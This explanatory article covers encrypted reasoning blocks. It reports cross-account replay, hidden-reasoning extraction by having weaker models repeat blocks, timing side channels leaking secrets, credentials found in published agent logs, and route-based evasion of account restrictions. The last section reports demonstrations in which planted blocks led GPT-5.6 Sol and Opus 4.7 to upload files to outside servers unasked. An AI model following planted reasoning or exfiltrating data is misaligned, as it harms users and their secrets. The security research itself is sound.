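Some developers had found before Green's post that OpenAI blocks did not work across accounts. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a failure in LiteLLM, a gateway that distributes an application's requests among several accounts or cloud regions. When LiteLLM sent a follow-up request to a different account from the first request, OpenAI's API rejected it with the message "Encrypted content organization_id did not match the target organization." An organisation is the unit to which OpenAI attaches API keys and billing,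 and it can have many users.

A Codex user quoted the same message in the forum thread *Codex App* after switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key. The thread existed by 24 May 2026, a few days before Green published. A project that pools ChatGPT subscriptions wrote in a 9 July note, cited by Schmalbach, that encrypted reasoning is tied to the account that produced it.

| Date | Source | What moved | Result |
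|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Kankute and colleagues | Blocks from gpt-5.1-codex, sent through the Responses API to Azure regions or OpenAI organisations with different keys | Organisation error |
| By 24 May 2026 | *Codex App* | A Codex session, from a ChatGPT login to an API key in a personal organisation | Organisation error |
| May 2026 | Green | OpenAI blocks, between accounts of unstated type | Accepted, and GPT-5.5 reproduced the content in one example |
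| Early July 2026 | Panfilov and colleagues | Blocks from strangers' published logs, including one from GPT-5.2 Codex | Read |
| 9 July 2026 | Project note cited by Schmalbach | Reasoning, between pooled ChatGPT subscriptions | Account mismatch |

The error reports that two organisation identifiers differ, so the server must have found one in the block. Kankute and colleagues attribute the error to OpenAI encrypting each block with the organisation's own key, but a server that simply tried the wrong key could report only that decryption had failed. A participant in the *Codex App* thread also noticed that the server could read an identifier, and suspected an outer layer of encryption common to all customers.

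The rejected strings in both forum threads begin with "gAAA", as Fernet tokens do. That format has no room for a readable identifier, so the server probably decrypted the block before comparing the identifiers. If so, the error is compatible with Green's single key and conflicts only with the idea that blocks work under every account.

None of the obvious explanations fully resolves this conflict. The different accounts Green describes may have belonged to one organisation, in which case the check would have passed. But Panfilov and colleagues read blocks that strangers had published, so this can't explain their results.

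OpenAI may also have changed the check over time. It would have had to be on in February, off for Green's tests in May, still off in early July and on again by 9 July. Switching it back on in July is plausible if OpenAI was already reacting to the researchers' disclosure. There is no evidence that it was switched off between February and May, and the *Codex App* thread leaves little time for that.

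Alternatively, OpenAI may record an organisation in some blocks but not others, depending on the account type or login method, and skip the comparison when there is nothing to compare. This would fit all five reports. It might also explain why OpenAI couldn't reproduce Green's findings, if its own test accounts were subject to the check. But this explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of results. A proper test would be to send the same block from two organisations of known type, on the same day and through the same endpoint.

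### Moving between clouds

There is less evidence on moving blocks between clouds. In the forum thread *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, a developer asked whether a conversation could move from OpenAI's API to OpenRouter, a gateway service, and then to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A participant posted a sample block for somebody in another organisation to try, but nobody had reported back. The participant also warned that an accepted block might have been silently dropped. Green later drew the same distinction between a block being accepted and being used.

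Amazon's Bedrock documentation contradicts the replay results for Claude. According to AWS's *ReasoningTextBlock*, the signature is a hash of all messages in the conversation, and changing earlier messages causes an error. If so, a block would be useless in any other session. But a hash has a fixed length, whereas the strings Green examined grew with the amount of reasoning. The description is probably imprecise or out of date, although Bedrock may have added its own check at some point.

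Whether a reasoning block is accepted can also depend on the route the request takes. Anthropic has since begun to tie some models' blocks to the preceding conversation, but OpenRouter says that its service allows edits to the history that Anthropic's API would reject for Fable 5.1. A likely reason is that OpenRouter uses older accounts. Anthropic says the rule applies to Fable 5.1 only for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, both on its own platform and on the large clouds. If so, a developer with a new account could avoid the restriction by sending requests through a company with an old one. This would not work for Fable 5.2, where the rule covers every account.

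### What binding costs gateways

A gateway is meant to treat several accounts or regions as interchangeable, but they stop being interchangeable once a reasoning block is bound to one of them. Suppose a gateway has two deployments with different keys and picks one at random for each request. Each follow-up request in a tool loop then has a 1/2 chance of reaching the deployment that made the first block. The chance that all five of five follow-ups reach it is (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. With four deployments, it is about 0.1%. Real gateways don't choose purely at random, but Kankute and colleagues found that errors became more frequent as users added deployments.

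LiteLLM could already send all of a user's requests to one deployment, but the user then couldn't use the capacity of the others. If each of four deployments allows 100 requests a minute, the user gets 100 instead of 400. LiteLLM could also use the previous response's identifier to send the next request to the same deployment, but clients such as Codex don't always include one.

The new solution labels each block with the deployment it came from. The gateway puts the label in both the item's identifier and the encrypted string, because Codex sometimes leaves out the identifier. When the block comes back, the gateway reads the label, removes it and sends the request to that deployment. Requests without a block can still go to any deployment.

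This restored tool loops but lost some of the gateway's benefits. A labelled request bypasses the gateway's own limits on requests and tokens per minute, since it would fail on any other deployment. The gateway also can't keep the conversation going if the original deployment goes down. The published code then falls back on the remaining deployments, where OpenAI would presumably reject the block. The first version also didn't cover streaming responses, which arrive piece by piece, so Codex users kept getting the error until a second fix on 3 March.

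The pooling project that Schmalbach describes faced a similar choice. Since 5 June, OpenAI has also encrypted the messages that a Codex agent sends to its sub-agents, so a pool has more state that it can't move. One user proposed keeping every sub-agent on the account where the job began, but the reseller's customer would then have to wait whenever that account is full instead of getting the extra capacity. The *Codex App* thread mentions a cruder solution, which is to delete the reasoning from the saved conversation. The rest of the session may then work elsewhere, but the model loses its earlier reasoning.

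Intermediaries can lose blocks even when no account check is involved. HelixML's *Adding support for Gemini thought signatures* (2026) describes how Helix, a platform for running AI agents, dropped Gemini's signatures without warning. Helix converts every provider's responses into OpenAI's older chat format, which has no field for a thought signature. The first tool call worked, but the next request failed because its signature was missing.

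Helix now keeps the signatures in a table, indexed by tool call identifier, and reattaches them before it contacts Google. All of Helix's connections to the model share the table, because one connection may handle the planning and another the final answer. Helix, as the intermediary, therefore has to store the state that the client used to carry. The published code keeps the table in memory and does not appear to save it to disk, so if the program restarted during a tool loop, the signatures would be lost and Gemini 3 would reject the next request. If Google ever tied signatures to accounts, the table would also need to record an account for each signature.

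Google documents a way to omit signatures, intended for tool calls that the client ran itself or that came from another company's model. The developer marks those calls so that the server skips the signature check. The conversation can then continue on Gemini, but without the reasoning behind those calls.

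## Whether encryption keeps the reasoning secret

A client can't decrypt the block that holds the reasoning trace, because it doesn't have the key. But it can find out what the block contains by sending it to the server, which has the key, and asking the model. Green couldn't get past the encryption, and Panfilov and colleagues later recovered hidden reasoning without breaking it.

### The model has to read the block

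In the earlier toy trace, the server encrypted the taxi hour 10 as 57. When the client sends the encrypted block back, the server decrypts it and adds the 10 to the text the model reads. If the client also sends a question about the hour and the model's answer includes the 10, the client can read the whole trace even though the key never left the server.

Cryptographers call a system that decrypts messages on request a decryption oracle. Providers can't entirely avoid building one, because the encrypted block is only useful if a model can continue from its contents. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning is at best "semi-hidden" unless the model can resist every attempt to make it repeat what it has read.

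Secrecy therefore depends on the model's refusal to repeat its reasoning. Providers train models to refuse, and they can also filter suspicious requests and answers. Refusal is much weaker protection than encryption, because a model that usually refuses may still reveal its reasoning if someone asks often enough. An attacker can use the same block for every attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%.

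It's also hard to define what the model should refuse. A user might reasonably ask why it booked the taxi for 10 AM, and a good answer would repeat part of the trace. A filter can block long passages copied from the trace, but it would probably miss a close paraphrase.

### One weak model is enough

According to Panfilov and colleagues, providers train their most capable models heavily against revealing their reasoning, while the cheaper models often have weaker safeguards. In July 2026, this difference mattered more because many models could read reasoning blocks from others in the same family, and Haiku 4.5 could read those of the much more capable Opus 4.8.

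The strongest model's reasoning is only as safe as the weakest model that can read it, because an attacker can choose which model to ask. Suppose six models can read a block. Five of them reveal its contents once in 1,000 attempts, and the sixth does so in half of all attempts. The attacker will ask only the sixth and will need two attempts on average, even if the provider makes the other five ten times more resistant.

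The researchers used Haiku 4.5 to read Claude's blocks, GPT-5.6 Luna for OpenAI's and Gemini Robotics 1.6 for Google's. With Haiku, the same request worked throughout their main test, but with Luna they had to vary the request and make several attempts. Better safeguards on the weakest model therefore make extraction harder.

Monitoring the strongest model doesn't help much. The attacker asks Opus an ordinary question, gets an ordinary answer with a block attached, and sends the suspicious request to Haiku. If the block comes from a log that somebody else published, the attacker never contacts Opus.

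Because no other model could read Fable 5's blocks, an attacker would have had to persuade Fable 5 itself to reveal their contents. This kind of restriction keeps attackers from using a model that is easier to persuade, but the model that wrote the trace still has to read it. The researchers' main results cover six Claude models, but not Fable 5.

### How much the researchers recovered

Panfilov and colleagues tested recovery on 120 programming problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. For each problem, they noted how many reasoning tokens the API reported for the original model. They then had the weaker model write out the contents of the block and sent the recovered text to the original model as ordinary input. This gave them a second token count from the same model to compare with the first.

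The reported median ratio of recovered to billed tokens was 1.00 for all three providers. Depending on the provider, between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summary that the provider returns. The comparison covers 17 models with 120 problems each, or roughly 2,000 traces.

The token counts are only indirect evidence that the text is right, because the researchers had no original traces to compare it with. If the recovered trace has 1637 where the original had 1627, the length is the same but the calculation is wrong. An omission in one place can also cancel out an addition elsewhere. The method also assumes that the billed counts are exact. For Luna, the researchers took the best of several attempts, and if they chose by length, that selection alone would produce some of the agreement in token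 counts.

Still, a model that was making up the reasoning would be unlikely to match the lengths of so many traces so closely. Harder problems generally need longer reasoning, so the lengths of invented traces would follow those of the originals to some extent, but not usually to within 5%.

Some traces also suggest that the weaker model was doing more than expanding a summary. For one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the summary describes Opus 4.8 working through the geometry step by step. The recovered trace shows Opus recognizing the problem and giving the correct answer, 60, before trying to solve it. Opus may really have remembered the answer, but Haiku, which wrote out the trace, could also have recognized the problem and added the answer itself.

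Extracted traces can be checked directly on open-weight models, because anyone can see the originals. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a different extraction method on three such models and recovered up to 66.4% of traces almost word for word, with a length within 10% of the original and at least 90% of the tokens matching. The figure was as high as 80% on problems from other datasets. These rates don't carry over directly to Haiku or Luna, because both the method and the models were different.

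The attacks that Panfilov and colleagues reported worked in early July 2026 but no longer worked by August. According to their summary, the providers stopped them largely by checking more strictly where a block came from. The providers may not all have introduced fixes at the same time. When Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) ran a variant of the attack in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Google had already blocked it, but it still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

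While it worked, the method was cheap. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace. This comes to 120 million tokens in each direction, so the estimate implies a combined price of $6 for a million input and a million output tokens. At $1 for input and $5 for output, for example, the total is

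120 × $1 + 120 × $5 = $720.

The arithmetic is right, but the estimate covers only the recovery. Someone also has to pay for the stronger model to generate the reasoning. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price of $20 per million output tokens, 120 million reasoning tokens would cost $2,400. Failed attempts would add to the cost. But most traces are probably shorter than 12,000 tokens, and an attacker who collects blocks from published logs gets the reasoning for free.

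Hidden reasoning can also contain harmful detail that is missing from the answer. In one case, Opus 4.8 reasoned about how thieves steal certain cars, but its answer contained only harmless advice for manufacturers.

### Why a trace is worth copying

Providers mainly worry about distillation by competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is only about 670 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts the same month.

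These companies may not have needed the hidden traces. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The resulting explanation may differ from the reasoning that led to the answer, but it can still serve as training data.

Reasoning is very useful for training because it shows how to reach an answer. For example, the largest prime factor of 8,139,881 is 5,003. A student model trained on the answer alone has to infer how to get it from the question. A trace shows which small primes the stronger model tried, that 1,627 divides the number, and that the quotient, 5,003, is prime. The student can learn to imitate these steps and use them on other numbers.

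In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured the difference using DeepSeek's open-weight model R1. They trained two small student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on R1's output for about 10,000 questions. MATH500 contains 500 competition math problems, and JEEBench also covers physics and chemistry.

| Further training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
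|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| R1's traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Training on traces beat training on answers in every column, by between 7 and 22 percentage points. For Qwen on MATH500, however, most of the gap arises because training on answers made the model worse, while training on traces raised its score by just one point over no further training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimized it for this test. The other three columns are better evidence that models learn something new from traces. But Llama's score on a programming test fell from 13.1% to 9.8% after training on R1's traces.

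It's less clear how much stolen traces could help a competitor. Raymond (2026), in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, points out that the August study did not show that anyone could use recovered reasoning to build a model as good as the leading ones. The researchers didn't train a competing model on the traces they recovered.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the recovered traces to look for signs of earlier copying. When they started the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a short piece of Opus 4.8's reasoning, Kimi's visible answer became more like Claude's, and in some cases almost identical. They saw no comparable effect with another model, Inkling. This fits Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot, but it's weak evidence that Kimi learned from hidden traces, because Kimi could have picked up Claude's style from ordinary answers, which Moonshot could have collected without any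 reasoning blocks.

### Rebuilding a trace from what is visible

A competitor doesn't need the original trace if training on an imitation works almost as well. Zhang and colleagues used traces from open-weight models to train a model that writes a plausible trace from a question, its answer and, optionally, a summary of the reasoning. They then applied it to the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning, and trained Qwen on the results.

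| Further training for Qwen | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Traces rebuilt from the answers alone | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Training on the rebuilt traces instead of the answers raised the student's MATH500 score from 68.4% to 76.0% and its JEEBench score by 16 points. Training the student directly on the summaries ruined its performance, but the summaries became useful once another model had expanded them. Collecting the 10,000 answers and summaries cost only about $173, not counting the computing power for the training.

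Qwen already scored 71.2% on MATH500 before any of this training, so its true improvement is 4.8 points, not 7.6.

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from GPT-5.4 mini. The model that rebuilt the traces had learned from R1, and anybody can train a student on R1's own traces. Doing so gave the same score as the rebuilt traces on JEEBench and came within four points on MATH500. For Llama, R1's own traces worked better than the rebuilt ones on both tests. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at these problems, so the student had little to gain from GPT-5.4 mini.

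The results look worse for providers when the attacker starts with a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much smaller version of R1. Qwen scored 63.2% on MATH500 after training on that model's own traces, and 73.2% with traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's output. On JEEBench, the scores were 19.7% and 31.6%. This setup is closer to the situation providers fear, in which the hidden model is much better than any model the attacker has.

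Using 15,000 questions instead of 10,000 also raised the MATH500 score, from 77.6% to 80.8%. The main results give 76.0% for 10,000 questions, though, so differences of a point or two probably don't mean much.

Javaheri and colleagues argue that even these experiments underestimate the attacker, because a serious competitor would continue training after distillation. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its developers reinforce the attempts that reach the right answer. Imitating traces helps a student model find, at least occasionally, solutions it would previously have missed, and reinforcement learning then makes it find them more reliably.

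Experiments compared student models trained on real traces with students trained on traces that a small model had expanded from summaries and answers. The first experiment used an open model, whose original traces were available. The students trained on real traces did better immediately after distillation, but the gap had essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. The experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini used extracted traces, and the final scores were again similar.

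If this holds more generally, someone who extracts the hidden reasoning gains little over someone who uses what the API returns openly. But the evidence comes from mathematics and from student models with at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. The main comparison also leaves out GSM8K, an easier test on which student models trained on expanded traces sometimes lost more of their earlier knowledge. Nobody has shown that expanded summaries work equally well for training a large model on long programming tasks.

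Providers could stop returning summaries, which Anthropic's newer models omit by default. In the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini, this would have lowered the attacker's scores by about four points on MATH500 and two on JEEBench. Removing detail from the answers would hinder attackers more, but Javaheri and colleagues object that it would hurt honest users just as much. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a competitor who wants to train on it. The researchers think looking for patterns across many requests is more promising, although attackers can make this difficult by spreading their requests over many accounts.

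Hiding the trace still protects some information. A rebuilt trace can't reliably reproduce a password that the model considered but never mentioned in its answer or summary, and it isn't a record of what the model actually thought. For R1, where the originals were available, the traces that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt with the weaker model were good enough for training but differed considerably from the originals. They were about 81% as long and scored 53 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap.

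### What length and timing reveal

A client can learn something about hidden reasoning without reading it or asking the model to repeat it. Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length, so a long block means the model thought for a long time. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens, and anyone can measure how long the model takes to respond.

Green tested whether this could reveal a secret. He put one byte, eight zeros and ones, into an application's instructions and told the model never to disclose it. He then gave the model a task that required little reasoning if a particular bit was 0 and a lot if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, so the model was technically following its instructions. But the amount of reasoning differed, which changed the length of the block, the token count and the response time.

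He ran 80 trials, ten for each bit of the byte, which had four zeros and four ones. Both the amount of reasoning and the response time gave a usable signal. Response time matters more in practice, because users of an ordinary chat application can measure it without seeing a reasoning block.

Single measurements are noisy, but an attacker can repeat them. If one measurement identifies a bit correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote over nine measurements is wrong about 2% of the time. Recovering a 20-character password, at eight bits per character, would take 20 × 8 × 9 = 1,440 requests, which is slow but feasible for a program.

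Green had less success extracting the instructions that OpenAI and Anthropic give their own models. He concluded that there are none when developers call the models through the API. The models' replies still referred to such instructions, and further prompting produced plausible but invented ones. He did recover secrets that were in an application's instructions.

Better encryption wouldn't stop this leak. A provider could pad every block to the same length, but the token count would still appear in the API's usage report, and the response time would still vary. Keeping the reasoning on the server would remove the block but would not hide the token count or the response time. To hide the response time completely, the provider would have to make every answer take as long as the slowest one.

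Green suggests that models may have to check whether they are allowed to reason about something before they start. But he points out that the check itself often requires reasoning, which takes time and tokens. A simpler precaution is for developers to keep passwords and other secrets out of the model's input unless the task needs them.

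## Private data inside blocks that users cannot read

Many tasks need secrets. An agent that deploys a website needs the server's password, and one that books a flight may need a passport number. If the model repeats these details in its reasoning trace, the reasoning block contains a copy of them.

An encrypted block can contain both the model's reasoning, which the provider wants to hide, and the keys, names and files the model reasoned about, which the user wants to protect. Encryption hides both from strangers unless someone gets a model to repeat the trace. But users can't read the block either, so they can't check it for passwords before sharing it.

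The user can't edit a password out of the block either, because any change invalidates the block's authentication tag. They have to keep the whole block or delete it. Asking the model what the block contains isn't a reliable check, because the refusal training that protects the provider's secret can also make the model refuse honest users.

When the API returns a summary of the reasoning, the summary can leave out almost anything, including a password. In one example from Panfilov and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a long counting problem, but the summary contained no mathematics, only remarks about how to present the answer.

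*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave confidential information in its answers to users who weren't entitled to it, but often included passwords in the readable summaries of its reasoning.

### Why traces repeat private data

Researchers can study this most easily in open-weight models, whose traces are readable. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) invented 20 user profiles with 26 details each, such as age and health conditions. (This is Tommaso Green, not the Matthew Green who ran the replay tests.) They gave each model a profile and a situation, such as booking a restaurant table, and asked about one of the details. The model had to decide whether sharing it was appropriate. They also told the model to use placeholders for the details in its reasoning.

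The models mostly did not follow these instructions. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their traces or fewer, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5%. The share of traces with private data ranged from 19% to 78% across the models and was about half for six of them.

The researchers then read 100 of the traces that contained private data. About three quarters of the leaks were simple recall of a single detail. When a question concerned the user's age, for instance, the model began by writing down the age. It didn't need the number to decide whether to share it with a restaurant, which has no use for a guest's age.

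When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of reasoning traces containing private data rose by about 12 percentage points. The answers became about 10 points more likely to protect private details, so a developer who saw only the answers would conclude that privacy had improved.

Green and colleagues also had a second model replace private details in the traces with placeholders before the first model wrote its answer. On average, protection of private details in the answers improved by 3 points, but sharing of the details the models were supposed to share fell by 8 points. With a commercial API that hides its traces, only the provider could do this.

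These experiments used invented people, and most of the questions were direct requests for a personal detail, which makes recall more likely. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested a situation closer to a real service. The model's instructions contained the records of three invented people, one of whom was logged in, and a rule against giving that person the other two records. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

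One small model, Olmo 3 7B Think, repeated protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data.

Otroshi Shahreza also tested whether a model would reveal another person's record after it was removed from the instructions and remained only in the reasoning carried over from an earlier turn. When asked what it had found, Olmo repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. A model can therefore still use a record deleted from the visible history if the old reasoning remains.

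### Asking an agent to remove secrets

Panfilov and colleagues found that requests to clean up a conversation or project repeatedly caused leaks. Suppose a developer wants to publish a project and asks a coding agent to remove its API keys, which work like passwords for programs. The agent finds three keys in the files. In its reasoning, it lists each key next to the placeholder that will replace it. It then edits the files and reports that it has replaced three keys. The client saves all of this, including the reasoning block, in a session log.

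The developer also wants to publish the log, so they search it for the three keys and delete every visible copy. Neither this search nor a program that scans for strings in the usual format of an API key finds the keys in the block, because the ciphertext doesn't contain them as readable text. The developer then publishes the project, which contains no keys, and the log, which still contains an encrypted list of all three.

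The researchers found a case like this in a published log, where GPT-5.2 Codex listed in its reasoning the API keys it needed to remove before a repository could go on GitHub. In another log, a user had pasted an API key into the chat. Haiku 4.5 wrote out the key in its reasoning, followed by a note not to repeat it in the response.

Telling the agent to be discreet probably won't help much, given the results with open-weight models. A safer approach is to have an ordinary program replace the keys before the agent opens the files.

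### What a scan of public logs found

To see how common such leaks are, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent trajectories (logs of individual agent sessions) from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. They recovered the text of 315,320 reasoning blocks by having weaker models repeat it. About three quarters of the blocks came from GPT models and the rest from Claude. Two language models then searched this text for sensitive data.

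Leaks were found in 1,028 blocks (0.3%) and 328 trajectories (4.9%). The rate for trajectories is higher because each contains 47 blocks on average and counts as leaking if any one of them leaks.

If every block had the same independent chance of leaking, we would expect about

1 − (1 − 0.0033)<sup>47</sup> ≈ 14%

of trajectories of average length to leak. The actual rate is much lower because the leaks are concentrated in a few sessions. The 328 affected trajectories have about three leaking blocks each. This makes sense, since a model that needs a database password for one step will often need it again for the next, though some of the concentration may simply come from very long sessions.

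The 4.9% rate is more relevant to someone deciding whether to publish a log, because people usually publish whole sessions. It isn't a good estimate of a typical user's risk, because the researchers didn't sample agent sessions at random and both rates include benchmark runs, in which agents work with data about invented people. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones. That's plausible, since people presumably avoid publishing their most sensitive sessions, but the scan didn't cover private logs.

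### How many of the secrets were real

The study's headline figures are 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Both figures include data from benchmarks. The table shows how they relate to the other totals, counting each distinct value once.

| Type of data | All sessions | Without benchmark sessions | Of these, only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
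| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| *Subtotal* | *912* | *681* | *59* |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| **Total** | **941** | **704** | **64** |

Panfilov and colleagues report 912 items across all sources and 704 from genuine user sessions, but the 704 includes 23 items in the "other" category, which the 912 excludes. The comparable totals are 912 and 681 without that category, or 941 and 704 with it.

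Benchmarks affect the personal information count most, accounting for 163 of its 367 items. ClawBench, for example, gives the agent an invented identity with a passport and a payment card and has it complete tasks such as booking a flight. All nine payment cards in the scan came from benchmark sessions. However, the researchers note that these sessions may also contain real secrets belonging to the people who ran them, so the count of 704 may omit a few genuine leaks.

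The invented person's details are public and help to check the recovered text. The researchers found the person's email address in the reasoning of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which is more direct evidence that the recovered text is real than matching token counts.

The 704 items also vary greatly in importance. File and repository paths make up 279 of them, and most of these are probably harmless. The 62 API keys and 33 passwords are more serious. Some of the personal information concerns people who had nothing to do with publishing the log. One Sonnet 4.5 trace appears to list a hair salon's customers by name, with their treatments and what they paid.

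The automated labelling makes all of these counts uncertain. The first labeller was meant to flag too much, and flagged 27,165 blocks. Many of its finds were placeholders or names of settings with no values attached. The second labeller judged 6,950 of the flagged blocks and kept 1,028. It was told to count doubtful cases as real and to ignore any statement that a key had expired. The researchers didn't report testing whether the keys worked, which would have meant using strangers' credentials. The 126 credentials are therefore strings that look genuine, and some had probably stopped working by the time of the scan.

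The count could also be too low, because it leaves out any real secrets in the remaining 20,215 flagged blocks, which the second labeller didn't judge. The researchers deleted the recovered secrets after counting them, which was right for the people affected but means that nobody can recheck the labels.

Of the 704 items, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the log, where anyone could read them without decoding a block. The other 64, or 9%, appeared only in the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the user may have removed these items from the visible text before publishing it, or that the model may have taken them from its memory, which can hold notes from earlier sessions.

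Copying errors could also explain some of the 64. If the weaker model got one character of a long key wrong while writing out the trace, an exact search of the visible log wouldn't find it, and the key would count as appearing only in the reasoning. Of the 64, 11 are API keys, which are long random strings.

So the blocks added at most 64 items to what these logs already exposed. But the other 640 items would have remained in the blocks even if every user had carefully cleaned the visible text. The larger number is therefore a better guide to what a user risks by cleaning only the text they can read.

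### Before and after sharing a log

Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing all reasoning blocks and other opaque fields from a log before publishing it if the agent processed anything private. This should include compaction items, which can carry data from a much longer stretch of conversation. The user still has to remove private data from the visible text, including tool results and any reasoning summaries.

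Readers lose very little when the blocks are removed, since they couldn't read them anyway. The main drawback is that nobody can resume the run from the published log with the model's reasoning intact. Developers who need to do this can keep a complete copy, but should protect it as they would a file of passwords. The researchers advise against storing such copies in shared repositories or workspaces, even after cleaning the visible text.

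Panfilov and colleagues say that once a log with reasoning blocks is public, users should treat everything the model reasoned about as exposed. The most urgent step is to cancel and replace any exposed credentials, so that copied keys no longer work. Deleting the log also helps, but other people may have downloaded it, and a code repository normally keeps old versions of deleted files.

This is still necessary after the providers' fixes in summer 2026, because someone may have read the blocks before then. Providers could also invalidate their old encryption keys so that old blocks no longer open, but that wouldn't help with blocks already read.

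Users also can't tell which credentials a block contains. If an agent had access to twelve keys and repeated two of them in its reasoning, the user has to replace all twelve. Names, addresses and dates of birth can't be replaced, so the user can only take down the log and warn the people concerned. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers should at least tell users when personal information enters the hidden reasoning. A similar notice for credentials could spare the user from replacing the other ten keys.

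## Genuine blocks that carry someone else's instructions

Publishing a log with its reasoning blocks can expose the publisher's secrets. It can also harm someone who downloads the log and continues the session. Their client sends the old blocks to the server, and the model treats them as its own earlier thinking. If somebody has inserted a block from another conversation, the model may act on it, and the user can't read the block to find out why.

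### Integrity, authenticity and provenance

A block has integrity if nobody has altered it since the server made it. It is authentic if the provider's model wrote the reasoning inside. Its provenance is the conversation it came from. A user who continues a session needs all of its blocks to have come from that session.

Suppose Ben asks a model to book a taxi two hours before his noon flight. The model works out that the taxi should come at 10 AM, and the server gives Ben's client a block with the ciphertext 57 and the tag 8302 from the earlier toy example. Ana's flight leaves at 6 PM, so her taxi should come at 4 PM. Somebody copies Ben's block into her conversation, and her client sends it to the server.

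| Property | Ben's block in Ana's conversation |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Holds, because the ciphertext is still 57 and the tag still matches |
| Authenticity | Holds, because only the provider has the key that produces 8302 |
| Provenance | Fails, because the model wrote the block for Ben |

The server accepts the block. The model then reads that it has already chosen 10 AM, and may book Ana's taxi six hours early. Such a block is like a genuine prescription with no patient's name on it. The pharmacist can check the signature, but not whether the doctor examined the person at the counter.

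The documentation for Claude says that the signature on a thinking block verifies authenticity, but doesn't mention provenance. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the signature field is "used to verify that thinking blocks were generated by Claude", and Anthropic described it in nearly the same words in 2025. Panfilov and colleagues attribute all their replay attacks to the lack of any check on provenance.

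### How a foreign block gets into a conversation

Long agent runs are expensive, so people have a good reason to continue a published run instead of starting again. A stranger could add a block to such a run before sharing it. The same risk applies to cached sessions and any session from a third party.

Green describes another route in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant and keeps each customer's conversation history in the customer's browser. With every message, the browser sends the history to the shop's server, which forwards it to the model. If the server doesn't check the history first, a customer can add a reasoning block to it. Green warns that this could make the model behave unpredictably, but he doesn't demonstrate an attack on an application.

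A block planted in a public log has to work under the victim's account. In 2026, moving blocks between accounts worked in some tests and failed in others. The dishonest customer may not have this problem, because all the shop's customers reach the model through the shop's account, so a block from one customer's chat comes from the same account as any other customer's chat.

### What the demonstrations showed

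Panfilov and colleagues planted instructions in reasoning blocks twice. In one demonstration, o4-mini had produced a block in which it accepted a rule about backing up presentations to an outside server. The researchers gave this block to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that adds a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the file to that server, although the request hadn't mentioned a backup.

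The other demonstration used a long research run from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve language models through further training. The researchers inserted a block written by Haiku 4.5 near the end of the run. When Opus 4.7 continued the work, it kept notes on its research methods in a text file and sent the file to an outside server after every change.

In both cases, a small model wrote the block and a more capable one followed it. The extraction attacks went the other way, from a capable model to one that was easier to persuade. The direction matters for one-way rules such as the one that protected Fable 5 in July 2026, which kept Fable 5's reasoning secret but let in other models' reasoning. The researchers don't report trying to steer Fable 5.

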